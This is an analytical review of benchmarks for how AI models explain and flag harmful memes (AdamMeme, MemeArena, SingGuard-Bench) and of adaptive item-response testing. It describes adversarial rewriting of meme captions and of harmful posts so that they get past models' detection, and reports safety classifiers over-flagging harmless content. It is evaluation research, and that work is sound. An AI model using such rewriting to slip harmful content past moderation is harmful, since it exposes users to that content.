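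Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For a category with about 240 items and a failure rate of 20 per cent, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues say that Step-1v and Step-1o-Vision both fail more often on disability than they do overall. The difference is clear for Step-1v, which failed on 17.9 per cent of disability items against an average of 9.7 per cent. For Step-1o-Vision the rates are 7.0 and 5.0 per cent, a difference of about five failures.

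Animals were the hardest category for six of the 11 models, including GPT-4o. This may be because models know less about jokes at animals' expense. The mining agents may also have put memes in this category that do little to encourage cruelty, in which case a model that found no such harm would have been right.

### What the combined failure rate hides

The small rises in the first table make rewriting look like a minor difficulty. They are small mainly because most of the items are original memes. If *w* is the share of rewritten memes, *F*ₒ the failure rate on the originals and *F*ᵣ the rate on the rewrites, the combined rate *F* is

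*F* = (1 − *w*)*F*ₒ + *wF*ᵣ, and so *F*ᵣ = *F*ₒ + (*F* − *F*ₒ)/*w*.

For GPT-4o, 318 of the 1,895 items were rewritten memes, so *w* is about 0.17. Its failure rate rose by 1.48 points, which implies a failure rate of between 9 and 10 per cent on the rewrites, compared with 0.70 per cent on the originals.

The difference is clearest for memes about race. GPT-4o failed on none of the 200 originals, but its combined failure rate of 3.53 per cent on 258 items implies about nine failures, all on the 58 rewrites. The figures below are calculated from the published rates and item counts, and Chen and colleagues do not report them.

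| Model and category | Failures on original memes | Failures on rewritten memes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, race | 0 of 200 (0%) | about 9 of 58 (16%) |
| GPT-4o, all categories | about 11 of 1,577 (0.7%) | about 30 of 318 (9%) |
| Doubao-Lite, race | about 34 of 200 (17%) | about 36 of 64 (56%) |
| Doubao-Lite, all categories | about 367 of 1,577 (23%) | about 189 of 409 (46%) |

By the same calculation, all 11 models fail more often on the rewrites. The gap ranges from about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o to about 23 for Doubao-Lite.

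Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust model because its failure rate rose least. Its rise is still the smallest in percentage points when rewrites are separated from original memes. The order reverses in relative terms, because GPT-4o failed about 13 times as often on rewrites as on originals, while Doubao-Lite failed only twice as often. The percentage-point comparison matters more to a moderator because it shows how many additional memes a model would misunderstand. The relative comparison suggests that a near-perfect score on the original memes is weak evidence of how well a model will handle milder ones.

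### Why this is not a clean before-and-after comparison

Milder wording may not explain all of this difference, because the rewritten memes are not a random sample. Each time the score falls, the search moves to another meme with a similar misbelief. If Doubao-Lite is poor at recognising one stereotype, the search therefore keeps returning to it, and a disproportionate share of the rewrites come from topics on which the model was already weak.

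The 64 memes about race that the Refiner rewrote may include many of the 34 that Doubao-Lite had already failed in their original form. If they include all 34, rewriting raised the number of failures on those 64 memes only from 34 to 36.

GPT-4o's result for race is better evidence because the model had passed all 200 originals, so each of its nine or so failures was on a picture whose original caption it had explained adequately. The choice of topics cannot explain why it then failed, though it may make the failure rate, 9 out of 58, higher than it would be on randomly chosen memes about race. Some of the nine failures could also be due to differences between reference answers.

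The algorithm records a score for every meme before and after rewriting. Publishing the failure rates before and after for only the rewritten memes would remove the problem of topic selection, and rewriting another, randomly chosen set would show how typical those memes are.

The same difficulty affects the search for specific weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that most of the rewritten memes about race in Doubao-Lite's test concerned racial stereotypes, anti-Black bias and dehumanisation, and they interpret these topics as the model's weak points. They may be right, but these topics could also dominate because they are common in the source collections, which would give the search more similar memes to find.

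Average scores in all categories fell over successive rounds of rewriting and levelled off at around the sixth. This may be because few new items were being added by then, rather than because the test had found most of the weaknesses. GPT-4o's searches averaged only about four rewrites, so few of them would have reached the later rounds. If each average covers all the items up to that round, those few searches would barely change it, even if they were still finding problems.

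### Are the rewritten memes still harmful?

The most serious doubt is whether memes remain harmful after AdamMeme rewrites their captions. The method assumes they do, but the Hateful Memes Challenge used caption changes as one way to create harmless counterparts to hateful memes.

Chen and colleagues' main example shows how hard this can be to judge. A picture of two people with a goat originally carried a crude joke about bestiality as its caption. GPT-4o explained what was wrong with it and scored 8. In the new caption, the speaker asks whether "that guy" is treating the goat, then curses someone called Carl because he is. GPT-4o described a light-hearted scene of veterinary care and scored 5. Chen and colleagues consider this a weakness because the model did not connect the goat with a familiar kind of dark joke. But a person who had never seen the first caption might well read the second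 one as GPT-4o did. A score of 5 also counts as a pass, so this example does not add to the failure rate.

Three human experts rated a sample of the new captions. The paper reports a sample of 200, with 15 from each category, but eight categories of 15 make only 120. On what appears to be a three-point scale, the captions averaged 2.71 for readability, 2.06 for coverage (how fully they conveyed the misbelief), 2.06 for suitability as test material and 1.74 for diversity. Chen and colleagues take the coverage rating as a sign that the rewritten memes preserve the original meaning.

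That reading is generous, because the score is in the middle of the scale. An average of 2.06 could mean that nearly every caption partly conveyed the misbelief, or that about half conveyed it well and half poorly. None of the reported questions was about whether the meme was still harmful. The coverage score can't show this, because a caption can mention a false belief in order to reject it. For example, "Nobody has robbed this shop, least of all the Freedonians" refers to the stereotype in the shelf meme but rejects it. A rater who thought a meme harmless would presumably have given it a low suitability score, so suitability is indirect evidence of harmfulness, but its average was no higher than the average for coverage.

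A very small change can remove the harm from a meme. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) describes MemeCF, a dataset of memes with suggested edits that would reverse their labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed the edits, three other models checked them, and people reviewed the results. In one meme, changing "molly", a name for a drug, to "music" makes a harmful meme harmless. In another, a caption about how slave owners mistreated slaves becomes harmful if "disciplined" replaces "mistreated". For 2,374 of the 3,018 memes in the section on harm, the decisive cue was in the text alone. These edits show that an instruction to tone down the text can easily remove the words that make a meme harmful, but because they were meant to reverse the label, they do not show how often AdamMeme's Refiner does so by accident.

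The doubt affects GPT-4o's result most. If a tenth of its 318 rewrites had become harmless, but the reference answers still described a harm and the Scorer failed GPT-4o for finding none, that would account for all of its roughly 30 failures. About 30 per cent of Doubao-Lite's rewrites would have to be faulty in the same way to explain the rise in its failure rate from 23 to 46 per cent. The finding that models do worse on milder captions is therefore more secure for the weaker models, though the problem of topic selection remains.

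A better check would be to show people a mix of rewritten memes, originals and known harmless memes, without saying which were which, and ask whether each was harmful and why. The researchers could then recalculate the failure rates using only the rewrites that people still considered harmful.

### Human checks of the grading

The evidence for the grading is better. The three experts scored 616 answers, seven for each combination of model and category, using the Scorer's instructions and reference answers. Their average score was 6.18, almost the same as the Scorer's 6.20. But the Scorer was somewhat stricter than the experts, failing 24.00 per cent of the answers (about 148) compared with their 19.99 per cent (about 123).

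If the scoring was equally strict for every model, the ranking would stay the same and the true failure rates would be about a sixth lower. The published check does not show whether it was, because it combines the results for all the models. The check also included only 56 answers from each model, too few to detect a small bias for or against any of them.

Chen and colleagues report an agreement between the judge and humans of 73.8 per cent on which answers failed and 56.7 per cent on the scores. They argue that the first figure supports setting the threshold at 4. It is unclear whether these figures correct for chance. If 73.8 per cent is the share of identical verdicts, the agreement is poor, because a judge that passed every answer would match the human verdicts 80 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, it would be about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the figure already includes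 such a correction, the agreement is good. In either case, the result does not show that 4 is a better threshold than 3 or 5, because Chen and colleagues report it for only one threshold.

Because the experts had the same reference answers as the Scorer, a mistake in a reference could have misled both. Reassuringly, in a separate check the experts rated the references 2.92 out of 3 for soundness and 2.91 for informativeness. They gave them only 2.25 for conciseness. The long reference answers could put models that reply briefly at a disadvantage, because the Scorer also considers depth and detail.

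The experts also sorted 200 memes by type of harm, and their choices matched the agents' 80.6 per cent of the time. Since the sample covered all eight categories evenly, this figure mostly measures whether the agents named the right kind of harm, and is less useful for judging whether they were right to call a meme harmful at all.

### GPT-4o as author, judge and competitor

GPT-4o is one of the 11 models tested and also the model behind every agent. When GPT-4o is the target, its answer is compared with a reference answer based on analyses of the same meme by three copies of GPT-4o. Its failure rate of 0.70 per cent on the original memes therefore partly measures how consistent it is with itself.

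If GPT-4o consistently misinterprets a certain kind of meme, the reference will contain the mistake, and GPT-4o will get credit for repeating it when it is the model being tested. Another model that interprets the meme correctly may lose marks. The 11 models' average scores don't measure how often this happens.

GPT-4o's failures on rewritten memes are easier to interpret. When it disagrees with a reference it wrote itself, the new caption has probably made the meme ambiguous enough for the model to read in two ways. The caption may have made the harm hard to see or removed it entirely.

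Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some bias is unavoidable. They add that many newer models train on text generated by GPT-4o and so tend to give similar answers, which may help those models too. They rely on several candidate answers and the human checks to limit this bias, and plan to add other models and more human involvement. Adding other models is the most promising of these measures because they may not share GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o's first place does depend on the method, since it came sixth of 15, behind Qwen-VL-Max, in Chen and colleagues' later *MemeArena*, which uses judges from several model families.

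### Finding harm without a hint

AdamMeme's question apparently names the kind of harm, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can notice that a meme is harmful without being told, as a moderator must. It also has no memes meant to be harmless, so a model that found a stereotype about foreigners in every picture could do quite well on the nationality category.

Chen and colleagues say they wanted to go beyond detection because a yes-or-no label shows little about a model's reasoning. This is a convincing reason to test explanations, but the failure rate still does not measure how well a model would moderate a website.

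Results on yes-or-no questions are much worse. *MemeTAG* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) reports a best F1 score of 66.44 per cent for GPT-4o at deciding whether memes were harmful, even when given descriptive tags. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* tests newer models on a similar question, using the 354 test memes from HarMeme, a COVID-19 collection that AdamMeme also draws on. Of these memes, 124 are labelled "harmful" and 230 "harmless".

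The paper gives each model's accuracy and its AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes. When a model answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of two rates: *a*, the share of harmful memes it flags, and *b*, the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. For GPT-5.5, an accuracy of 69.49 per cent means 246 correct answers, and the AUROC is 0.6073. So

124*a* + 230*b* = 246 and *a* + *b* = 1.2146,

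which gives *a* = 0.31 and *b* = 0.90. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 92 of 124 (74%) | 43 of 230 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5 | 39 of 124 (31%) | 23 of 230 (10%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 31 of 124 (25%) | 19 of 230 (8%) |
| Always answering "harmless" | 65.0 | 0 of 124 (0%) | 0 of 230 (0%) |

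Kimi K2.6, a fourth model, scored 61.8 per cent, lower than the score from always answering "harmless". GPT-5.5 and Gemini missed most of the memes that the annotators labelled harmful, even though both models are much newer than GPT-4o.

These results are not measured on the same scale as AdamMeme's failure rate. The annotators used a broad definition of harm, and some of the apparent misses may be political jokes that the models reasonably considered harmless. The models also had to answer with a single digit, so they could not explain borderline cases. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that a model can explain a harm once someone has named it and still not flag it unprompted. Researchers could test this directly by asking one model about the same memes with and without naming the category, and including some harmless memes in both sets.

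### Claude, Gemini and newer models

AdamMeme's results leave out Google's Gemini models as well as Claude. Chen and colleagues say in one part of the paper that they left Gemini out because of refusals, and in another that they did so because of the cost of access. They accept that leaving these models out limits the results, and want to find ways to get answers from them. Reporting refusals as a separate outcome would help, because a model that refuses to discuss a meme is of little use for explaining it but might still flag it correctly. A later Claude model did best in the yes-or-no test on HarMeme.

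No published study appears to have rerun AdamMeme on models released in 2026. A rerun would need a new judge, because GPT-4o is now weaker than many of the models it would grade and might mark down a correct interpretation of a meme that it had missed. But failure rates from a different judge would not be comparable with those of 2025.

The closest evidence on explanation comes from *MemeBench* (2026), which tests how well models interpret memes that depend on cultural knowledge, whether harmful or not. A response succeeds only if two judge models agree that it covers all four aspects of the meme's meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 60.3 per cent of the 1,253 items, GPT-5.6 Sol on 40.9 and Claude Opus 5 on 38.3. When three aspects were enough, the figures rose to 73.5, 55.5 and 50.4 per cent. Current models evidently still miss much of what memes mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first here but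 did poorly on HarMeme, which is further reason not to assume that a model good at explaining memes is also good at flagging harmful ones.

Newer models are also vulnerable to rewritten text without pictures. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 80.3 per cent of rewritten harmful posts got past seven leading language models while remaining recognisably harmful.

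## Changing the viewer or the rule: MemeArena and SingGuard-Bench

AdamMeme rewrites a meme's caption. Three months later, in October 2025, Chen and colleagues published *MemeArena*, which leaves the meme as it is and varies the viewer, on the idea that harm depends partly on who is looking. In one of the paper's example memes, Donald Trump questions official advice on face masks and gives an absurd reason. A public policy expert might object that the meme politicises public health, while a casual viewer might see only a joke that makes light of the pandemic.

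### One meme, three viewers

MemeArena uses 750 harmful memes, 250 from each of the three collections that AdamMeme draws on. For each meme, GPT-4o invents one viewer with a close connection to the subject, one with a moderate connection, and one with no connection who comes across the meme by chance. For the shelf meme with the tour bus caption, these viewers might be a Freedonian tour guide, someone who once went on holiday to Freedonia, and someone who has never heard of the country. GPT-4o then writes a task for each viewer, which gives 2,250 tasks.

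A target model answers each task in two parts. It first gives background knowledge, such as the stereotype that Freedonians steal, without judging the meme. It then uses that background to explain the harm, for instance by saying what the caption and the empty shelves together imply.

The tasks printed in the MemeArena paper ask a model to explain a meme's risks to the viewer. They assume that the risks exist, so MemeArena does not test whether a model can tell who would find a meme harmful. Some also specify the risk. In one meme, Barack Obama tells Joe Biden that he is endorsing him, and Biden replies "Thanks, Denzel", confusing Obama with the actor Denzel Washington. All three tasks for this meme direct the model towards the danger of confusion or misinformation. None mentions race, although mistaking one Black man for another is a familiar insult. A model that raised this point might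 lose marks for not following its instructions.

The published rankings combine all three viewers, so they do not show whether models explain memes less well to people who lack the background. MemeArena is also not adaptive, because GPT-4o writes the tasks from the meme alone, without using the target models' answers.

### One guideline from several judges

Four of the 15 target models also act as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2, Step-1o and Qwen2.5-VL (32B). Together they write a reference answer for each meme, which the paper calls a guideline:

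1. The software picks one judge's answer at random as the first version.
2. It then picks another model's answer, and a judge that did not write that answer.
3. This judge compares the answer with the current guideline and merges them into a new version. The instructions do not reveal which text is which.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used an answer from every model.

The same guideline is used for all three viewers, so an answer for someone who has never heard of Freedonia is compared with a text that may combine material for an expert and for a beginner. This could favour answers that include everything over answers that suit the viewer.

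Five human experts rated 50 finished guidelines and gave them average scores of 2.50 out of 3 for soundness and 2.53 for informativeness. AdamMeme's references, which GPT-4o wrote alone, scored about 2.9 on both. The two evaluations used different raters and different memes, so the comparison does not prove that the merged guidelines are worse, but it gives no sign that merging improved them. In a separate check, ratings for soundness and informativeness fell when the first answers from non-judges came in, then rose and levelled off around the eighth round.

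### From comparisons to a ranking

For each task, the software draws answers from three models, and the judges compare them in pairs. They consider whether each answer follows the instructions, whether its background knowledge is correct and free of padding, and whether its reasoning is relevant and accurate. They then choose an overall winner or declare a tie. Based on the published counts, the judges made about 5,600 comparisons, or roughly 54 per pair of models.

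A method called Bradley-Terry turns these results into ratings. If models *a* and *b* have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*_b, the probability that *a* wins is

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_b − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Gemini 2 has a rating of 1,448 and GPT-4o has 1,054, a gap of 394 points. The formula gives Gemini 2 a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−394/400)), or about 91 per cent, of winning a comparison between them.

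The software chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If *W*ₐ_b is the number of times *a* beat *b*, it maximises the sum of *W*ₐ_b · log *P*(*a* beats *b*) over all pairs, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The better-known Elo system, from chess, uses the same probability formula but updates the ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. Bradley-Terry avoids this by fitting all the results at once.

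| Place | Model | Rating | Comparisons won (%) | Place in AdamMeme, by failure rate (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2 (judge) | 1,448 | 89.68 | – |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-VL (32B) (judge) | 1,308 | 79.97 | – |
| 3 | Gemini 1.5 | 1,303 | 79.71 | – |
| 4 | Qwen-VL-Max | 1,100 | 60.30 | 9 |
| 5 | GPT-4o mini | 1,094 | 58.99 | – |
| 6 | GPT-4o (judge) | 1,054 | 54.20 | 1 |
| 7 | Pixtral (124B) | 1,042 | 53.25 | – |
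| 8 | Step-1o (judge) | 1,024 | 51.13 | 2 |
| 9 | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 1,006 | 48.97 | 6 |
| 10 | Step-1v | 914 | 38.77 | 3 |
| 11 | Doubao-Pro | 869 | 34.41 | 10 |
| 12 | LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 819 | 29.08 | 5 |
| 13 | Pixtral (12B) | 747 | 22.40 | – |
| 14 | Doubao-Lite | 693 | 17.96 | 7 |
| 15 | LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 578 | 10.65 | – |

Gemini 2's lead is clear, but the order in the middle of the table is less certain. GPT-4o's win rate is based on 820 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than three percentage points. The win rates of the two models below it are within that margin.

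A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. When Chen and colleagues added four newer models, Gemini 2.5 and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL each won over 95 per cent of their comparisons, while Gemini 2's win rate dropped to 82.13 per cent and GPT-4o came eighth. This does not mean that Gemini 2's or GPT-4o's explanations had become worse. AdamMeme's failure rate avoids this problem, because adding a new target model leaves the other models' results unchanged.

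### Agreement between judges

To test for bias, Chen and colleagues ranked the models by each judge's votes alone and compared each ranking with the one from the judges' joint vote. They measured agreement with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. They repeated the test with other kinds of reference answer.

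| Reference answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 | Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | Step-1o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeArena's guideline | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Written by people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Each judge's own analysis | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The average of 0.89 is low mainly because of one judge, Qwen2.5-VL (32B), which ranked itself higher and Gemini 2 lower when its own analyses were used as references. This is the paper's clearest evidence of a judge favouring its own answers. A general bias towards its own style is unlikely to be the cause, because the same judge scored 0.97 without references. Its answers probably did well because they resembled the references, which it had also written.

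AdamMeme has the same arrangement when GPT-4o is the target. In MemeArena, though, when GPT-4o used its own analyses as references, it gave Gemini 2 by far the highest rating, ahead of itself. This is mildly reassuring about AdamMeme, although choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one answer out of 10.

The NDCG scores are puzzling. Under the printed formula, a random ranking of 15 models would score about 0.81 on average, and a reversed one about 0.61. A score of 0.98 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and 0.68 would mean a judge had almost reversed the order. Chen and colleagues describe a much smaller disagreement, so they may have used a version of the measure that gives the top places even more weight.

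Whatever the formula, the scores measure agreement with the joint vote, not correctness. Each judge helps to decide that vote, and all four could make the same mistake. The evidence on correctness comes from 50 comparisons that human experts also judged. The joint vote matched the experts 68 per cent of the time, which Chen and colleagues describe as close alignment. GPT-4o alone matched them 72 per cent of the time in one table and 64 per cent in another. With 50 comparisons, a four-point gap is two answers, so this check cannot show that four judges are better than one.

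The judges are also among the models being ranked. A judge never merges its own answer into a guideline, but Chen and colleagues mention no such rule for the final votes. Gemini 2's first place does not depend on its own votes, because GPT-4o's votes alone produced the same ranking as the joint vote, with Gemini 2 first and GPT-4o sixth. The effect of judges voting on their own answers is unknown for closer results, but Chen and colleagues could measure it by recounting without those votes.

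### Why the rankings differ from AdamMeme's

GPT-4o ranks first in AdamMeme and sixth in MemeArena, but four of the five models above it in MemeArena were not in AdamMeme. Among the eight models in both benchmarks, GPT-4o drops only from first to second, behind Qwen-VL-Max.

The rankings still differ substantially. The two benchmarks put ten of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models in opposite orders. Six of the ten include Qwen-VL-Max, and another is Doubao-Lite and Doubao-Pro. Doubao-Lite failed much less often than Doubao-Pro in AdamMeme, but in MemeArena Doubao-Pro won about twice as large a share of its comparisons as Doubao-Lite did.

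The scoring may be one reason. A failure rate counts only poor answers, while a comparison rewards the better of two good ones, so a model that rarely fails can still lose often to fuller explanations. GPT-4o's ratings fit this pattern, as it was almost level with Gemini 2 at avoiding padding but nearly 400 points behind on the accuracy of its reasoning. The scoring does not explain the results for the Doubao models, because Doubao-Lite had both the higher average score and the lower failure rate in AdamMeme.

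The tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues erased the text from AdamMeme's pictures but don't mention doing so for MemeArena. MemeArena also requires a two-part answer, which could help models that would otherwise reply briefly.

MemeArena and AdamMeme may have tested different versions of the same models. MemeArena gives dated versions for many of its models, but AdamMeme gives none. MemeArena also lists Qwen-VL-Max as "qwen-max-2025-01-25", without the "vl" that appears in the identifiers of the other two Qwen models. This may be a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which model was tested, and Qwen-VL-Max is the model whose position changed most.

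The change of judges is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-4o's votes alone reproduced MemeArena's ranking. But GPT-4o used the panel's guidelines, so the references could still matter. The selection of memes could also matter. AdamMeme took similar numbers from each category of harm, as sorted by GPT-4o, while MemeArena took equal numbers from each source collection. AdamMeme's rewritten captions are not the cause, because the Doubao models and Qwen-VL-Max ranked in much the same order on the original memes.

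No experiment has separated these possibilities. To do so, researchers would have to run the same dated model versions on the same memes and change one feature at a time, starting with the question or the scoring.

Chen and colleagues also ranked MemeArena's 15 models by how accurately they labelled memes from the three source collections. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on all three. Gemini 2 was second from last on HarM, at 60.96 per cent, despite winning nearly 90 per cent of its comparisons in MemeArena. The researchers suggest that contamination may have helped GPT-4o with labelling. GPT-4o may also just be better at labelling memes than at explaining them, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

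### SingGuard-Bench: changing the rule

Organisations that moderate content disagree about harm, just as viewers do. A children's website may ban pictures that a medical forum needs. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes a family of models, from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, that check content against rules the user supplies in ordinary language. The paper also introduces SingGuard-Bench, which tests such models on many sorts of content besides memes.

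SingGuard-Bench has 56,340 examples: 40,663 pictures, 13,677 combinations of picture and text, and 2,000 examples whose correct label depends on the rules supplied with them. An example in the last group is "unsafe" if it breaks any of its rules and "safe" otherwise, so a hateful meme can be "safe" if its rules cover only gambling and medical advice. Every model gets the same examples, so the benchmark is static even though the rules vary from one example to the next.

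The 2,000 examples fall into four groups of 500. The next table gives an invented example for each group and the accuracy of three models. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-32B-Thinking are general-purpose models from Alibaba. SingGuard-slow is the version of SingGuard that checks each rule in turn before answering.

| Usual label → label under the active rules | Invented example | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B-Thinking (%) | SingGuard-slow (%) |
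|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | Tour bus meme, with a new rule against accusing tourists of crimes | 52.4 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | Bakery meme, with rules on other subjects | 94.4 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | Tour bus meme, with rules on other subjects | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | Bakery meme, with a new rule against advertising food | 38.0 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

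SingGuard-slow's higher average comes entirely from flagging more of the content that breaks a rule. It is no better than the Qwen models at not flagging permitted content. It still flagged 28 per cent of the content that it would usually consider unsafe but the rules allowed, compared with 8 per cent of the content that was safe under both sets of rules. The model's usual idea of harm apparently still influences it after the rule has changed, though the newly allowed content may also be harder to judge.

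Supplying the rule makes it less uncertain whose view of harm should count. An adaptive test of memes could do the same by giving the target and the judge the same written rule. If the target then missed the accusation in the tour bus meme, it would be less likely that it did so because it had a different idea of what counts as harmful.

Rules can be ambiguous too. In one example from Bai and colleagues, an active rule is titled "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments", and the picture shows a rhinoceros near water. The model judges the picture safe because the rule does not say that such pictures are unsafe. A reader who took the rules as a list of banned subjects would judge it unsafe. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that unclear or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent judgements.

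### Flagging too much

The larger part of SingGuard-Bench uses the usual labels and shows how often models flag harmless material. Of its examples, 37,156 (68 per cent) are benign but sensitive, such as medical, artistic or educational content. Readers can calculate the share of harmless items that each model flagged from the number of examples and the precision and recall that Bai and colleagues report.

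| Model | Unsafe pictures flagged (%) | Harmless pictures flagged (%) | Unsafe picture-text items flagged (%) | Harmless picture-text items flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 99 | 68 | 100 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74 | 17 | 98 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 3 | 97 | 52 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53 | 8 | 67 | 0.2 |
| SingGuard-8B | 96 | 15 | 100 | 0.7 |

LLaVAShield, another safety model, caught nearly every unsafe picture but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on pictures was 50 per cent, while a program that called every picture safe would have scored 74 per cent. Qwen3-VL-4B flagged almost everything that combined a picture with text. A test with only harmful items, such as AdamMeme or MemeArena, would not reveal this over-flagging.

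How often a model over-flags depends on the type of content. LLaVAShield flagged far more harmless pictures than harmless picture-text items, while the two Qwen models did the reverse. A developer who measured false alarms on only one type could get a very misleading result.

Even SingGuard-8B's false-alarm rate of 15 per cent on pictures could be a problem in practice. If one sensitive picture in a hundred were unsafe, the model would raise about 15 false alarms for every unsafe picture it caught. Some of the false alarms in the benchmark might be due to wrong labels, because Bai and colleagues checked the data with several models and mention no human check.

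SingGuard-Bench also has attacks like the tour bus meme, in which the picture and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. On the part of the benchmark with these and other disguised requests, SingGuard-8B caught 92 per cent of the unsafe items, Llama Guard 4 caught 68 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B caught 27 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B's tendency to flag picture-text items therefore did not help it find hidden harm.

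SingGuard's lead is partly to be expected, since the same team built the model and the benchmark and trained the model on similar kinds of attack and rule change. The SingGuard-Bench results also include no closed models such as GPT-5.1. On the Hateful Memes Challenge, which the team did not create, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 87.8 per cent and SingGuard-8B had 85.7.

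## Locating the boundary on a common scale: GETA and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

SingGuard-Bench gives every model the same items, so its scores are easy to compare. Scores from an adaptive test are harder to compare because models can get different items. If two models each fail half of their rewritten captions, but one received much milder captions, that model probably understands memes better, and the failure rates don't show it. Exam designers have long dealt with this problem by placing questions and test-takers on one scale. GETA and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation apply the same idea to language models. Both use only text, and they test a model's behaviour or the values its answers express, not its recognition of harmful memes.

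### Ability, difficulty and information

The simplest way to build such a scale is the model that Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests. It gives each test-taker *m* an ability θₘ and each item *x* a difficulty βₓ. The chance of passing depends only on the difference between them:

*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ − βₓ)))

The chance is 0.50 when ability and difficulty are equal, and about 0.95 when the item is three units easier. An item's Fisher information measures how much it helps to estimate ability, and in the Rasch model it equals *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 for the matched item and about 0.045 for the easy one, so a tester needs five or six easy items to learn as much as from one matched item.

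Two models can take different items and still be scored on the same scale. Suppose model A passes two of three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and model B passes two of three with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. A model's most likely ability is the one at which its expected number of passes equals its actual number. For A this is about 0.8, because the chances of passing the three items are then 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2. For B it is about 1.8, one unit higher than A despite the same pass rate.

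Three items are far too few to be sure of that difference. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, or 1.3 units here. With 25 perfectly matched items, it would be 0.4.

The calculation also requires estimates of the items' difficulties, obtained beforehand by giving the items to a group of test-takers. This step, called calibration, produces an item bank. Computerised adaptive testing uses the bank to shorten the test. The software starts with a guess at the test-taker's ability, picks the unused item that provides the most information at that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. Under the Rasch model, the item it picks is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

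Some systems use a two-parameter model, which also gives each item a discrimination, *a*. The chance of passing depends on *a*(θₘ − βₓ), so it rises more steeply with ability when *a* is large, and the information becomes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing to allow for lucky guesses.

### Choosing from an existing bank

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, which applies this method to general-ability benchmarks. The researchers calibrated the items on answers from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a reasoning test with a bank of 5,600 items, ATLAS used an average of 41 items per model. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for a random set of 100 items. ATLAS stops when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, so it measures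 most models with about the same precision.

Fluid Benchmarking (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) instead gives every model the same number of items, drawn from a bank calibrated on 102 models. Choosing items adaptively produced more valid results than choosing them at random with the same scoring, but the advantage shrank as the test got longer.

These methods save much testing, but a fixed question bank can become outdated. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. The average error at the strictest stopping limit was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

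*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive selection to six safety benchmarks. On a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations, 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95 per cent of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers present this range as extra resolution among the safest models. Much of it comes from the scale, which stretches differences near 100 per cent. A safety score of 95.7 per cent means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 99.9 per cent means one, so the plain scores already show the difference.

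The reduction in test items is more convincing. Wherever adaptive selection could reach a correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking, it needed at most a fifth of the items.

### GETA: writing items of a chosen difficulty

GETA generates new items, so it does not run out of hard ones when models improve. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, started with 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets on social bias, ethics and toxicity, and collected answers from eight models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. They used this data to train two estimators and a generator that writes items to a given specification. One estimator is for a model's ability, meaning how far its answers conform to the values being tested, and the other is for an item's difficulty and discrimination.

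The test runs for ten rounds, and in each round the software does the following for every model:

1. It sets the desired difficulty equal to the model's current ability estimate.
2. The generator, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, writes 100 items intended to have that difficulty.
3. All eight models answer the items, and the estimator infers each item's actual difficulty from their answers.
4. The ten items closest to the desired difficulty count towards the model's ability estimate. Items that miss it by more than 0.5 go into a collection that the software uses to retrain the generator.

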